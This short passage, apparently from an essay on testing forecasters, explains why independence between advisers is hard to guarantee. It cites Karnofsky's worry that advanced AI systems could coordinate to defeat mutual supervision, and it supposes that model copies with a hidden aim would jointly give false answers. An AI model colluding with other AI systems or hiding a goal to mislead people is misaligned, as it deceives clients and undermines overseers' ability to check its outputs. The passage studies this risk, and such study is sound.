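Independence is hard to guarantee. Feinberg and Stewart's test fails if false experts coordinate their random choices, because they can then act as a single forecaster. Karnofsky worries that very advanced AI systems might coordinate so well that people couldn't use one to supervise another. They may not even need to communicate. If the three advisers are copies of one model whose training gave it a hidden aim, they will probably all give the same false answer. The chance that all three mislead the client is then close to 10%, and consulting a hundred copies would hardly reduce it.
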